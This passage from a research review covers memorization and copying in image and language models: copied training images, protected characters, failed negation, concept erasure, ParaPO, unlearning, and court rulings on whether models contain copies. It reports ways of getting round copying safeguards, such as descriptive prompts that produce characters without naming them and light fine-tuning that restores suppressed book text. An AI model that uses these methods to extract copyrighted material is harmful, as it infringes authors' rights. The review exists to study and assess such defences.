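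Somepalli and colleagues found a much higher rate in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 randomly chosen captions from its training data, and about 170 of the pictures, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 for similarity with a training image. They could search only 12 million of the more than two billion training images, so they must have missed some copies. The model's version of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, for instance, matched a training image outside those 12 million.

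Their measure also counted partial copies, such as a new subject in front of a copied background. When a prompt included the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print", the model reproduced a particular sofa from its training data about 20 percent of the time, whatever else the prompt described. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption the team had used as a prompt. A few stock words seem to have mattered more than the caption as a whole.

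Developers have since trained models on more carefully selected data with fewer duplicates, which reduces copying. According to *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion v1.4 is still the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that produce memorized images. Research on preventing such copies therefore relies heavily on this 2022 model.

That research mostly changes how the model generates a picture instead of instructing it not to copy. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) guides each generation step away from the original training image and towards a different picture that still fits the prompt. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shifts the model's attention towards the meaningful words in the prompt and away from the filler tokens that follow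 them. Pictures could then fit the prompt better without looking any more like the training image.

### Famous characters

A character such as Mario is harder to suppress than a photograph because he can appear in any pose or setting. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 characters from films, cartoons and video games, mainly on the open model Playground v2.5. The study used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to check whether each picture showed the character.

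They tried two defences. In the first, GPT-4 rewrote the user's prompt, following the instructions that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 uses to make requests for protected characters more generic. The second was a negative prompt. The table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V recognized, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is the rewritten version |
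|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, the best negative prompt removed about a third, and the two together removed 86 percent. If the defences had worked independently, about ten characters would have remained instead of four.

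Jain and colleagues prove a result that explains why rewriting the prompt and using a negative prompt work better together. The distance between the guided prediction and the negative prompt's prediction is *s* times the distance between the predictions for the two prompts. If both prompts are "Mario", that distance is zero, and the guided prediction is just the model's ordinary prediction for Mario, without the usual exaggeration. Once GPT-4 has rewritten the prompt, the two predictions differ, so subtracting one from the other has an effect. Jain and colleagues suggest adding the exaggerated difference to the empty prompt's prediction instead, so that two identical prompts would produce an arbitrary picture rather than the unwanted one.

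The phrase "copyrighted character" had no useful effect as a negative prompt. It describes a legal status rather than an appearance, so it gives the model little to subtract. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is an instruction not to violate copyright, which did reduce copying in some of Wei and colleagues' tests. To use the negative prompts that worked, a company would first have to determine which character a request might produce, and He and colleagues assumed that the company could do this.

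The pictures still roughly matched what users had asked for. A score for the presence of general traits such as "cartoon mouse" rose from 0.75 to 0.81 under the combined defence. On three other open image models, the combination cut the number of characters reproduced from between 25 and 34 to fewer than five. It worked less well on a video model, where 11 of 28 characters still appeared. GPT-4V's judgments were only 82.5 percent accurate, so the small counts are rough, but its errors can't explain a fall from 30 to four.

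In many of the failures, the prompt never named the character. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name produced 48 percent of the characters, and five well-chosen words produced almost as many. The most effective words were those that often appeared beside the character's name in captions from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. A rewritten prompt can easily contain such words. In He and colleagues' example, GPT-4 rewrote "Mario" as a sturdy middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the associated words, compared with 0.39 for those that worked.

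Commercial systems have added refusals, but their refusal rates vary widely. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The three models they ran on their own computers refused nothing. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1 percent of prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50 percent. Amazon's and Runway's models refused about 80 percent of the prompts that named the character, person or brand, and most of the named prompts they did not refuse were for logos. When prompts described the subject without naming it, the average refusal rate across all the models was 7 to 8 percent.

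Hoag and colleagues also report that most models produced recognizable characters, people or logos for 30 to 45 percent of prompts. That figure is much less certain than the refusal rates, which come from the companies' own error messages. The program that checked the pictures was right on only 67.7 percent of a labelled test set. Its published scores imply it flagged nearly half of the pictures that people had marked as not showing the intended subject, although some of those may have shown a different character or logo. The true rate could be well below 30 percent.

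### Why "no elephant" can produce an elephant

Unlike a negative prompt, an ordinary prompt has to mention an elephant to exclude one. The word "elephant" then influences the picture through cross-attention, just as it would in a request for an elephant. The model can leave the elephant out only if the text encoder represents "no elephant" differently from "elephant" and the image generator acts on the difference.

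Text encoders handle negation poorly. Many image generators use CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and models of this type perform at about chance level on captions containing a negation, probably because captions usually describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what it lacks.

A better encoder may not be enough. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version that used NegationCLIP, an encoder with extra training on negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two versions also used different guidance scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Still, the result suggests that the generator is part of the problem, perhaps because it rarely saw captions with negation during training.

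The same study covered eleven model versions and 4,800 prompts, such as "a non-red cup". A model could not pass by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse when the prompt excluded a property than when it requested it. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent. If the models had treated "non-red" as "red", they could have been right at most 15 percent of the time, so the negation had some effect, but usually not enough. In 41.5 percent of the failed requirements across all the prompts, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

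*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of pictures, one from a prompt that requested something and one from a prompt that excluded it. Nine people rated pictures from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and saw the excluded thing in 87 percent of the pictures that should have lacked it. When a prompt stated that there was no ambulance on a rural road, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all drew one. Only three of 600 pairs showed the thing solely in the picture that should have excluded it.

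Gautam and colleagues conclude that models fail to suppress what a prompt excludes but almost never reverse the prompt's meaning. Their comparison can't show whether mentioning the ambulance put it in the picture, because both prompts in each pair mention it. Testing this would require a prompt for the same road that doesn't mention ambulances, and Elfatairy and colleagues also leave such a control to future work. Few pictures of country roads would contain an ambulance by chance, so mentioning it probably did put it there. Language models seem to differ, since listing the forbidden words in the Taboo study made those words much less likely to appear.

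The wording of the exclusion also mattered. All three open models responded best to an opposite, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", and worst to negations such as "no streetlights". An opposite specifies what to draw. Similarly, language models handle a changed fact better when the prompt states the new answer.

Some commercial models do better. Gautam and colleagues scored how much less visible the excluded thing became, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely gone). On the same 1,200 pairs of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar advantage, but Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models. These scores come from automated detectors, which often disagreed with the human raters, and probably understate the successes. Nobody rated the commercial models' pictures by eye, so it is unclear how often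 a user of GPT-Image-1.5 would see the unwanted object.

Newer generators may have improved further. In *BizGenEval* (2026), a test of complex commercial images, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 76.7 and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 35.9 on one of the two overall measures. Neither negation study included Nano Banana Pro or its successor, Nano Banana 2.0. Better performance on complex requests suggests that these models would also handle exclusions better, but the two abilities don't always go together. FLUX.2-dev scored highest of the eleven models Elfatairy and colleagues tested when the prompt requested one property, with 76.3 percent, but scored only 42.6 percent when the prompt excluded one.

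Negative prompts don't require the model to interpret the word "no", but they can backfire too. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked attention in Stable Diffusion v2 over the 30 steps it took to make each picture. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, the model linked the word to the woman's face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, the link formed only around the eighth step, because the face had to take shape first. If the link formed too late, the object was already nearly complete and subtracting it changed only small details.

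Applying the negative prompt only in the first few steps sometimes created an object that would not otherwise have appeared, an effect Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. Subtracting the shape of a tower from a plain background leaves a tower-shaped mark, which the model may then turn into a tower. They recommend applying the negative prompt in the middle of the process, when there is something to remove but the picture isn't finished. They measured timing with only ten pairs of prompts and one model, so the best steps may differ for other prompts and models.

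### Erasing a concept from the weights

Developers can also change the model itself so that it no longer draws a certain character, style or object. To succeed, this approach, called concept erasure, has to block the target and its synonyms and leave everything else alone. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes three well-known methods. ESD uses the model's own predictions to train it to steer away from the concept, which in effect builds a negative prompt into the weights. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly from a formula that also protects other concepts. Receler adds small components to the model and trains them to block the concept.

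Newer methods can erase hundreds of concepts at once, but *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports that more thorough erasure still tends to damage the model's other abilities, while gentler methods leave the concept easier to bring back.

Ordinary fine-tuning on other concepts can also bring back an erased one. George and colleagues found that this happened with every erasure method they examined. The model can hardly have learned the concept from material about other concepts, so its weights must have kept much of it. This matters most for open-weight models, because people often fine-tune them.

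Leaving protected pictures out of the training data may not keep protected content out of a model's output either, as Bogen and colleagues warned. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives examples. CommonCanvas-XL-C trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, yet it drew recognizable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper shows a picture of each character from a dataset beside the outputs, which suggests that the training photographs included costumes or toys, for example. Photographers can license such photographs without owning the characters in them.

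### Do a few neurons hold a memorized image?

Erasing a whole concept removes too much when the target is a single memorized photograph. A developer who wants to remove one copyrighted picture of a car still wants the model to draw cars. In 2024, two teams proposed the more precise method of finding and disabling the small part of the network responsible for a memorized picture.

The first method, from *Finding NeMo* (2024), identifies neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to the caption of a memorized image, tests which of them affect the copying, and switches those off. The second adapts a technique called Wanda to rank individual weights by their size and by how strongly the caption activates them, then removes the highest-ranked ones.

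Kowalczuk and colleagues tested both NeMo and Wanda on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They counted an image as memorized if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it. Before treatment, the model reproduced 98 percent of the memorized images when given their original captions. That fell to 20 percent after NeMo and zero after Wanda. But the team could still recover most of the images from the treated models. The same test did not recover images that the model had not memorized, so the recovered images must have remained in the weights.

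They also found signs that no small group of neurons stores an image. Different inputs that produced the same image activated the network differently, and the two methods picked out inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. Fine-tuning the whole model against many such inputs removed the images more reliably than disabling selected parts did.

This is strong evidence that this model, at least, does not store memorized pictures in a few neurons. Dominik Hintersdorf, who led the NeMo work, is also one of three joint lead authors of the reply. NeMo's original observation still holds in a narrower form. Disabling a few neurons does break the link between a caption and its picture, which is enough to prevent most accidental copies, but the picture remains in a model that anyone can download.

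### What counts as a copy of a picture

Deciding whether such a method has worked is harder for pictures than for text. A program can count the words two passages share, but two pictures may have no identical pixels and still look the same to a person. Carlini's team therefore measured the average difference between pixels, but in a set of small test images, nearly all the closest matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes that resembled one another by chance. The team had to check instead whether a picture was much closer to one training image than to other similar ones.

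A strict pixel test can also miss recognizable likenesses. Stable Diffusion drew a recognizable Barack Obama, but the team did not count it as memorized because it was not close to any training photograph. Looser measures catch more but are harder to interpret. A picture might take a car from one photograph and a tree from another, and a single score for the whole picture could miss both, so Somepalli and colleagues also compared pictures part by part. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods of detecting and preventing copies did much worse when a model copied only part of an image.

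Copying a character is judged by whether a viewer would recognize the character, so a model could pass a pixel comparison and still fail this test. Non-literal copying of text raises a similar difficulty, but much of the research on text can avoid it by counting matching words. Research on characters can't, so its results depend heavily on the judge.

The means of control differ as well. An instruction to a chatbot is more text for the model to interpret, and the user can't set how strongly it counts. A negative prompt enters the sampling calculation at every step with a weight that the user or developer chooses. The rule for negative prompts can also be written as

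guided prediction = prompt + (*s* − 1) × (prompt − negative)

This has the same form as prior-aware decoding, the method Douglas and colleagues used to strengthen instructions to language models, with α equal to *s* − 1. Many image generators therefore offer as a standard setting what had to be added to language models. Not every product does, and DALL·E 3 did not let users set a negative prompt. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls this setting and can leave the negative prompt empty.

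## Does fine-tuning remove memorized text or hide it?

Fine-tuning mostly hides memorized text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, and it includes the instruction tuning and alignment training that turn a base model into a chatbot. Because it changes the weights, it could in principle delete memorized text, and it reduces copying much more than an instruction in the prompt usually does. But two teams have recovered much of the missing text by training chatbots a little further on other books.

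### What ordinary fine-tuning achieves

Some of the largest reductions in copying come from the tuning that developers do anyway. Chen and colleagues tested several base models, and chatbots built from them, for copying from novels, with no reminder about copyright in the prompt. The last column gives each model's score out of 100 on short factual questions about the books.

| Model | Passages continued almost exactly | Stories reusing more than five events | Stories reusing more than three character names | Factual questions |
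|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 21.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 23.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 13B (base) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 20.9 |
| Tulu 2 13B, with preference training | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 17.3 |

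Meta's tuning cut literal copying by Llama 3 70B from about 239 of the 2,274 prompts to about five. The reminder not to copy had made no difference to the base model.

The two 70-billion-parameter chatbots also scored between a quarter and a third lower on factual questions. Some of that drop may be due to longer answers, which chatbots tend to write and the score penalizes. But the tuning could also have made the models worse at recalling the books in general, not just their wording.

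The tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral copied less wording and fewer names than its base model but reused more plot events. The count rose from about 23 of 1,770 stories to 35, which could be chance. For the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2, it rose from about 5 to 27, which is less likely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that tuned models write better stories. An automated judge rated the fluency of Tulu's stories at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.0 for the base model's, and a rambling story contains few events that could match a novel's. The program that looked for matching events was also fairly rough, since people who checked its work found that about a third of the events it had flagged were not in the story.

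Ordinary tuning reduces copying from the web less than copying from books. *ParaPO* compares Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot built on it. When given the start of a passage, the base model reproduced about half or more of the continuation for 33.4 percent of web passages and 16.0 percent of book passages. For the chatbot, the figures were 19.9 and 1.2 percent. The chatbot was also slightly better than the base model at quoting famous works on request.

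### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

ParaPO, short for paraphrase preference optimization, uses examples from a model's own memorized text to signal which of its sentences are copies. Ordinary tuning doesn't provide this signal.

The researchers drew a million documents at random from a large collection of web text. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, had it write the next 32, and compared the result with the original. They chose the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely as the training set. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then paraphrased each passage, producing 16,000 pairs in which the model being trained should avoid the original and favour the paraphrase.

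The training itself uses direct preference optimization, a standard way of teaching a model from pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, it tries to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × (*P* − *O*))

*P* is the change in the paraphrase's log probability since training began, and *O* is the same for the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in *P* or *O* affects the loss. At the start, *P* and *O* are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises *P* to 10 and lowers *O* to −10, the loss drops to 0.13.

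A change of that size requires only a small drop in the probability of each token. A 96-token passage loses 10 in log-probability if its average token falls from a probability of 0.99 to about 0.89. Each correct token is still by far the most likely, but the chance of reciting the whole passage drops from 38 percent to less than 1 in 50,000. Preference training can therefore prevent long copies while leaving most of what the model has stored in place.

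On the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced book copying from 15.6 to 1.6 percent and web copying from 33.4 to 21.6 percent. None of the test passages were in the training set, so the model had learned something general about memorized text. Two comparisons support this. Book copying fell only to 11.8 percent when the model was trained on the paraphrases alone, with no originals to avoid, and to 12.6 percent when random web passages replaced the memorized ones.

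What the model learned is less clear. The researchers argue that it can distinguish memorized text from other text internally, which would answer one of the doubts about instructions not to copy. They checked 10,000 web documents outside the training set and found that the passages with the highest probability before ParaPO tended to lose the most probability. But stock phrases and standard notices also have high probabilities, so ParaPO may simply have lowered the probability of any text the model could predict well. Consistent with that explanation, the model also became worse at quoting when asked for a public-domain poem or the opening of a classic, with its success rate falling from 26.5 percent for the base model to 1.5 percent after ParaPO.

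### A switch for copying

To let the model still quote text when quotation is wanted, the researchers trained a version that follows the system prompt. They randomly assigned each training pair one of two fixed system prompts, "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". The paraphrase remained the preferred answer under "No", but they swapped the two under "Yes" so that the model learned to prefer the original. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

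The table compares the effect of this on Tulu 3 8B with the effect of an ordinary instruction not to copy. The creative-writing column gives the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or tokens) in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile, a public collection of training text.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Wanted quotations produced |
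|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Told not to copy, no extra training | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, set to "No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with switch, set to "Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The plain instruction had its largest effect on wanted quotations, removing more than a third of them, but it removed only about 3 percent of the overlap in creative writing. This makes sense if the model reacts to the request instead of to its own output, because asking for a poem by title is plainly asking for a quotation.

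Training the model to follow the instruction worked much better. Setting it to "Copying: No" reduced web copying by more than 60 percent and the overlap in creative writing by more than a quarter. Instructions had therefore failed partly because the model lacked suitable training. That may not be the whole reason, because the model learned to respond to two fixed phrases, and the researchers left more varied wording to future work. The model might still copy when a user asks it in ordinary English to be original.

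The model copied less with the switch set to "No", but it also produced only 10.5 percent of the wanted quotations. It quoted better at "Yes", where it copied nearly as much as before. Someone therefore still has to decide, for each request, whether copying is welcome. A developer could choose "No" for a story-writing product and "Yes" for a library catalogue, but a general chatbot receives both kinds of request, sometimes in the same conversation.

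The "No" setting also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of how good a chatbot's answers are, from 32.8 to 23.9. Without the ordinary preference data, the "No" setting cut web copying to 0.1 percent, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 5.2 and the model produced none of the wanted quotations.

ParaPO reduces longer copies more than short ones, the reverse of what Aerni and colleagues found for instructions. In Tulu's stories, the plain version of ParaPO cut the overlap of 11-grams from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, while the overlap of 5-grams stayed at about 97 percent. But 11 words or tokens is still short, and these tests don't show what happens to the rare copies of a hundred words or more. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chatbot. ParaPO also doesn't target copied plots and characters.

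Fine-tuning with a system-prompt switch hid memorized text rather than removing it. The same weights produced 10.5 percent of the quotations with one system prompt and 27.5 percent with the other, so the missing quotations were still in the model. Fine-tuning without a switch may also only hide text, but nobody tested whether the quotations lost that way could be recovered.

### Bringing the text back

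Most chatbots have no switch, so researchers need another experiment to find out whether the text is still there. They can train the chatbot further on books by other writers and see whether passages from the missing book reappear. If the passages do, the weights must have kept them, as with the erased concepts that returned in image models.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, did this with 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. They measured coverage as the share of a book's words that fall inside at least one matching run of five or more words, combining 100 outputs for every few hundred words of the book. The prompts contained no passages from the books, and the researchers did not count any phrases that a prompt happened to share with the book.

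The clearest result comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base model and the chatbot. The base model reached 92 percent coverage, with matching runs of up to 2,680 words. In the chatbot, coverage of the same books was only 10.5 to 24.5 percent. Further training on Haruki Murakami's novels raised coverage of books by other authors back up to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Coverage of two French novels followed the same pattern, although the extra training was entirely in English.

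OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved similarly. Before the extra training, its average coverage was 7.4 percent, with no match longer than 26 words. Afterwards, its outputs covered 91.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 79.2 percent of *The Hunger Games*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 gave much the same results for each book, except where Google's output filter blocked some of Gemini's answers. Across the three models, the longest matches exceeded 460 words.

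Several controls test where this text came from.

- **Author.** Training on Murakami brought back text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Five other randomly chosen pairs of authors gave closely similar results.
- **Copyright.** Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought back about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami did.
- **Machine-written text.** Training on synthetic stories added only slightly to coverage of the same novel and produced almost no long matches.
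- **Chance.** The team compared the test books with unrelated books and with outputs written for those books. The overlap was well below the main results.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the third control that the extra training works by reconnecting a model to text from its earlier training, which almost certainly included Woolf and could not have included the synthetic stories. That may be right, but the synthetic stories are also simpler than Woolf, and a model trained on them may learn to write simply, which would lead it away from Atwood's prose. Training on literary novels published after the models were built would distinguish between the two explanations. The control also covers just one test book. Neither limitation affects the main finding, because neither Woolf nor the synthetic stories contain *The Handmaid's Tale*.

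The headline coverage figures are somewhat inflated. Average coverage was 48.5 percent for test books by authors not included in the fine-tuning, but most of it came from very short matches.

| Length of match | Share of the coverage | Share of an average book |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 3% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

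A match of five to nine words is often a phrase that any novelist might write, and a model that makes 100 attempts at every scene has many chances to produce one. GPT-4o had 7.4 percent coverage before the extra training, which shows that a model can reach some coverage without reciting. Matches of 50 words or more, which cover 3 percent of an average book, are much firmer evidence of memorization. GPT-4o produced far more of a few books in such long runs, including 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

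The fine-tuning also made copying less predictable. In GPT-4o, about 40 percent of the matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the prompt was about. A single excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 prompts. Companies that fine-tune chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as writing in a house style, could bring back memorized text without meaning to, though the study doesn't show how often that happens.

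### How small a change is enough

A slight change to the model seems to be enough to bring the text back. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They gave each model 500 tokens of a book and measured how many words the model's next 30 tokens shared with the original. The base version typically continued *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly, but the chat version's continuations of all nine books barely resembled the originals.

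After a little extra training on other Gutenberg books, the chatbot scored about 0.9 out of 1 on *Alice*, and its scores on four more books rose noticeably. Its scores did not improve on the remaining four, which were two obscure titles and two that Project Gutenberg had added after the model's training ended. The extra training therefore did not make the chatbot better at guessing books it had probably never seen. The same training did not raise the base model's scores, so it made stored text accessible again without adding any.

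The team then compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. About 14 percent had changed by more than 1 percent of their original value, and about 0.15 percent had changed by more than 100 percent. The larger changes were mostly in the model's early layers, and more were in attention than in the feed-forward networks.

Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that sparse, localized changes are enough to undo the suppression. The experiment establishes the weaker claim that a small adjustment, made with little compute and none of a book's text, can restore most of a chatbot's ability to recite the book. In a model with 70 billion weights, 0.15 percent is still about 100 million. A large percentage change in a weight isn't necessarily important either, because a weight close to zero can double without much effect on the output. The training method adjusted the model through small add-on matrices,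 which limited the changes it could make. And the team didn't test whether the early-layer changes would have been enough by themselves.

One reason may be that the chatbot was responding to the page instead of continuing it, and was not avoiding *Alice* in particular. *Alice* has long been out of copyright, so Meta had little reason to suppress it. Ma and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has much less effect on what it has memorized. If so, extra training that rewards continuing a book would undo a conversational habit, not a specific defence against copying.

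The arithmetic of logits also supports the view that fine-tuning hides memorized text. If tuning lowers every memorized token's logit lead over the alternatives by a few units, long recitations become rare, and raising the leads by the same amount brings them back. Training could cause such a general shift without using the memorized book, which would explain why training on Murakami can restore text by Gaiman. This is a guess at the mechanism, since neither team measured logits, and Lemley and Cooper note that the reasons are not well understood.

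After the extra training, Llama 3.1 405B reproduced at most 80 percent of a book, compared with 92 percent for its base model. Fine-tuning may have erased the rest, more training might have recovered it, or the extra training may itself have damaged some of the stored text. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning leaves much of the memorized text in the model, but they don't rule out that it removes some.

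### Whether hidden text is still a copy

If a model has memorized a novel but the chatbot won't recite it, a court may have to decide whether the model contains a copy of the novel. If it does, every download of the model makes another copy, and a successful plaintiff could ask the court to order the model destroyed.

Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can contain copies. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote about it in 2026. Also in November 2025, England's High Court found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two courts heard different evidence about different kinds of model, so both could be right on the facts.

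The Munich court went further at the end of July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists memorization in the model as one of four infringements. The court reasoned that if a user can get a song out of the model, the model has copied it. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a compressed picture or recording with some loss of detail.

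Both German cases involved songs that the systems had produced, so neither settles how the law treats a model that contains a text but has been tuned not to produce it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, text that further training can recover seems to count as a copy, although a company could reply that the retrained model is no longer the one it released.

US law requires a copy to be "fixed", which means stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. When Lemley and Cooper's article appeared, no US court had ruled on whether a model can be a copy of the works it memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect a practical test, under which a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with fairly little effort. By their reading, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because a short prompt reliably produces the whole book. A model that produces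 a book only once in a thousand attempts probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense. They argue that such a model holds ingredients that form the book only when they happen to combine in the right way, and they compare it to a word processor, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain one.

The comparison to a word processor is weaker for memorized text than for most things a model could write. A model that has memorized *Coraline* is more likely to produce the book than nonsense, whereas a word processor has no such tendency. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this difference and call their conclusion tentative. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though not when he and Cooper completed the article.

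They mention Liu and colleagues' results but don't say how a practical test would treat them. They point out that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model that recites is no longer the one the public uses. This seems a fair reason not to count the hidden text as a copy in a hosted chatbot, unless the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI and Google did for the models in the study. It is a poor reason for an open-weight chatbot, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Llama users don't even need to do that, since Meta also released the base models, which recite without any extra training.

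Even if the weights contain a copy, a company could still win a copyright case. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe, and that fair use might protect it as it has protected training. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, emphasize the risk to the fair use defense. US courts allowed Google to scan millions of books partly because it kept the full texts secure. If a modest amount of further training can make a chatbot reproduce a book, the company's security looks weaker, and so does its claim to fair use. Liu and colleagues also argue that copies in the weights could make a developer liable in every country where it offers the model, even if it trained the model entirely in the United States.

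The length of the recovered text would matter in any such case, because copying part of a book can infringe only if that part contains enough of the author's own expression. Most of the five-to-nine-word matches would probably not meet that test individually, but the long runs from *Coraline* would.

More US rulings are on the way. A federal appeals court has ruled against a legal-research company that used material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw to build a competing product. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test how far its reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Hendrix reports that the judge in the combined cases against OpenAI accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November 2026. The main dispute in those cases is whether training was fair use, which the judge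 could decide without ruling on whether the trained model is itself a copy.

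## Can unlearning delete memorized text?

Unlearning can stop a model from reciting a particular text, but researchers have not yet shown that it can delete a whole book from a large language model without damaging the rest of the model. Many methods mainly hide the text. Newer methods pass some of the tests that earlier ones failed, but a little retraining weakens the effect of even the strong ones.

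### The model that never saw the text

Unlearning starts with a "forget set", the text to remove, and usually a "retain set" of related material that the model should still know. It succeeds completely if nobody can distinguish the result from a model trained without the forget set. Retraining from scratch would produce such a model, but Meta spent more than 184,000 GPU-hours training even a small model, Llama 2 7B (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?*). Deletion requests also keep arriving, and European privacy law gives a company 30 days to act on each one (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *MUSE*), so two requests a month apart could mean retraining twice.

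Successful unlearning should leave a model about as able to recite a book as a model that never saw it. Lee and colleagues trained one model on the Harry Potter novels plus articles from a fan wiki, and another on the articles alone. They gave each model the start of passages from the novels and scored the overlap between its continuation and the original from 0 to 100. The first model scored 99.8, and the second still scored 14.3 because any English continuation shares some words with the original. Unlearning the novels should therefore bring the first model's score down to about 14. A model that scores far lower may have become unnaturally bad at predicting the book, which can reveal that the book was in its training data.

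Even retraining from scratch does not help if someone keeps the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) recovered more of the deleted text by using the old and retrained models together than by using the old one alone, with scores 14 to 178 percent higher on its stricter measures. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

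### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + *η* × gradient of the loss

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of each step. The loss has no upper limit, so this training has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model if it runs too long.

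Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Its loss for each passage is

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × *D*)

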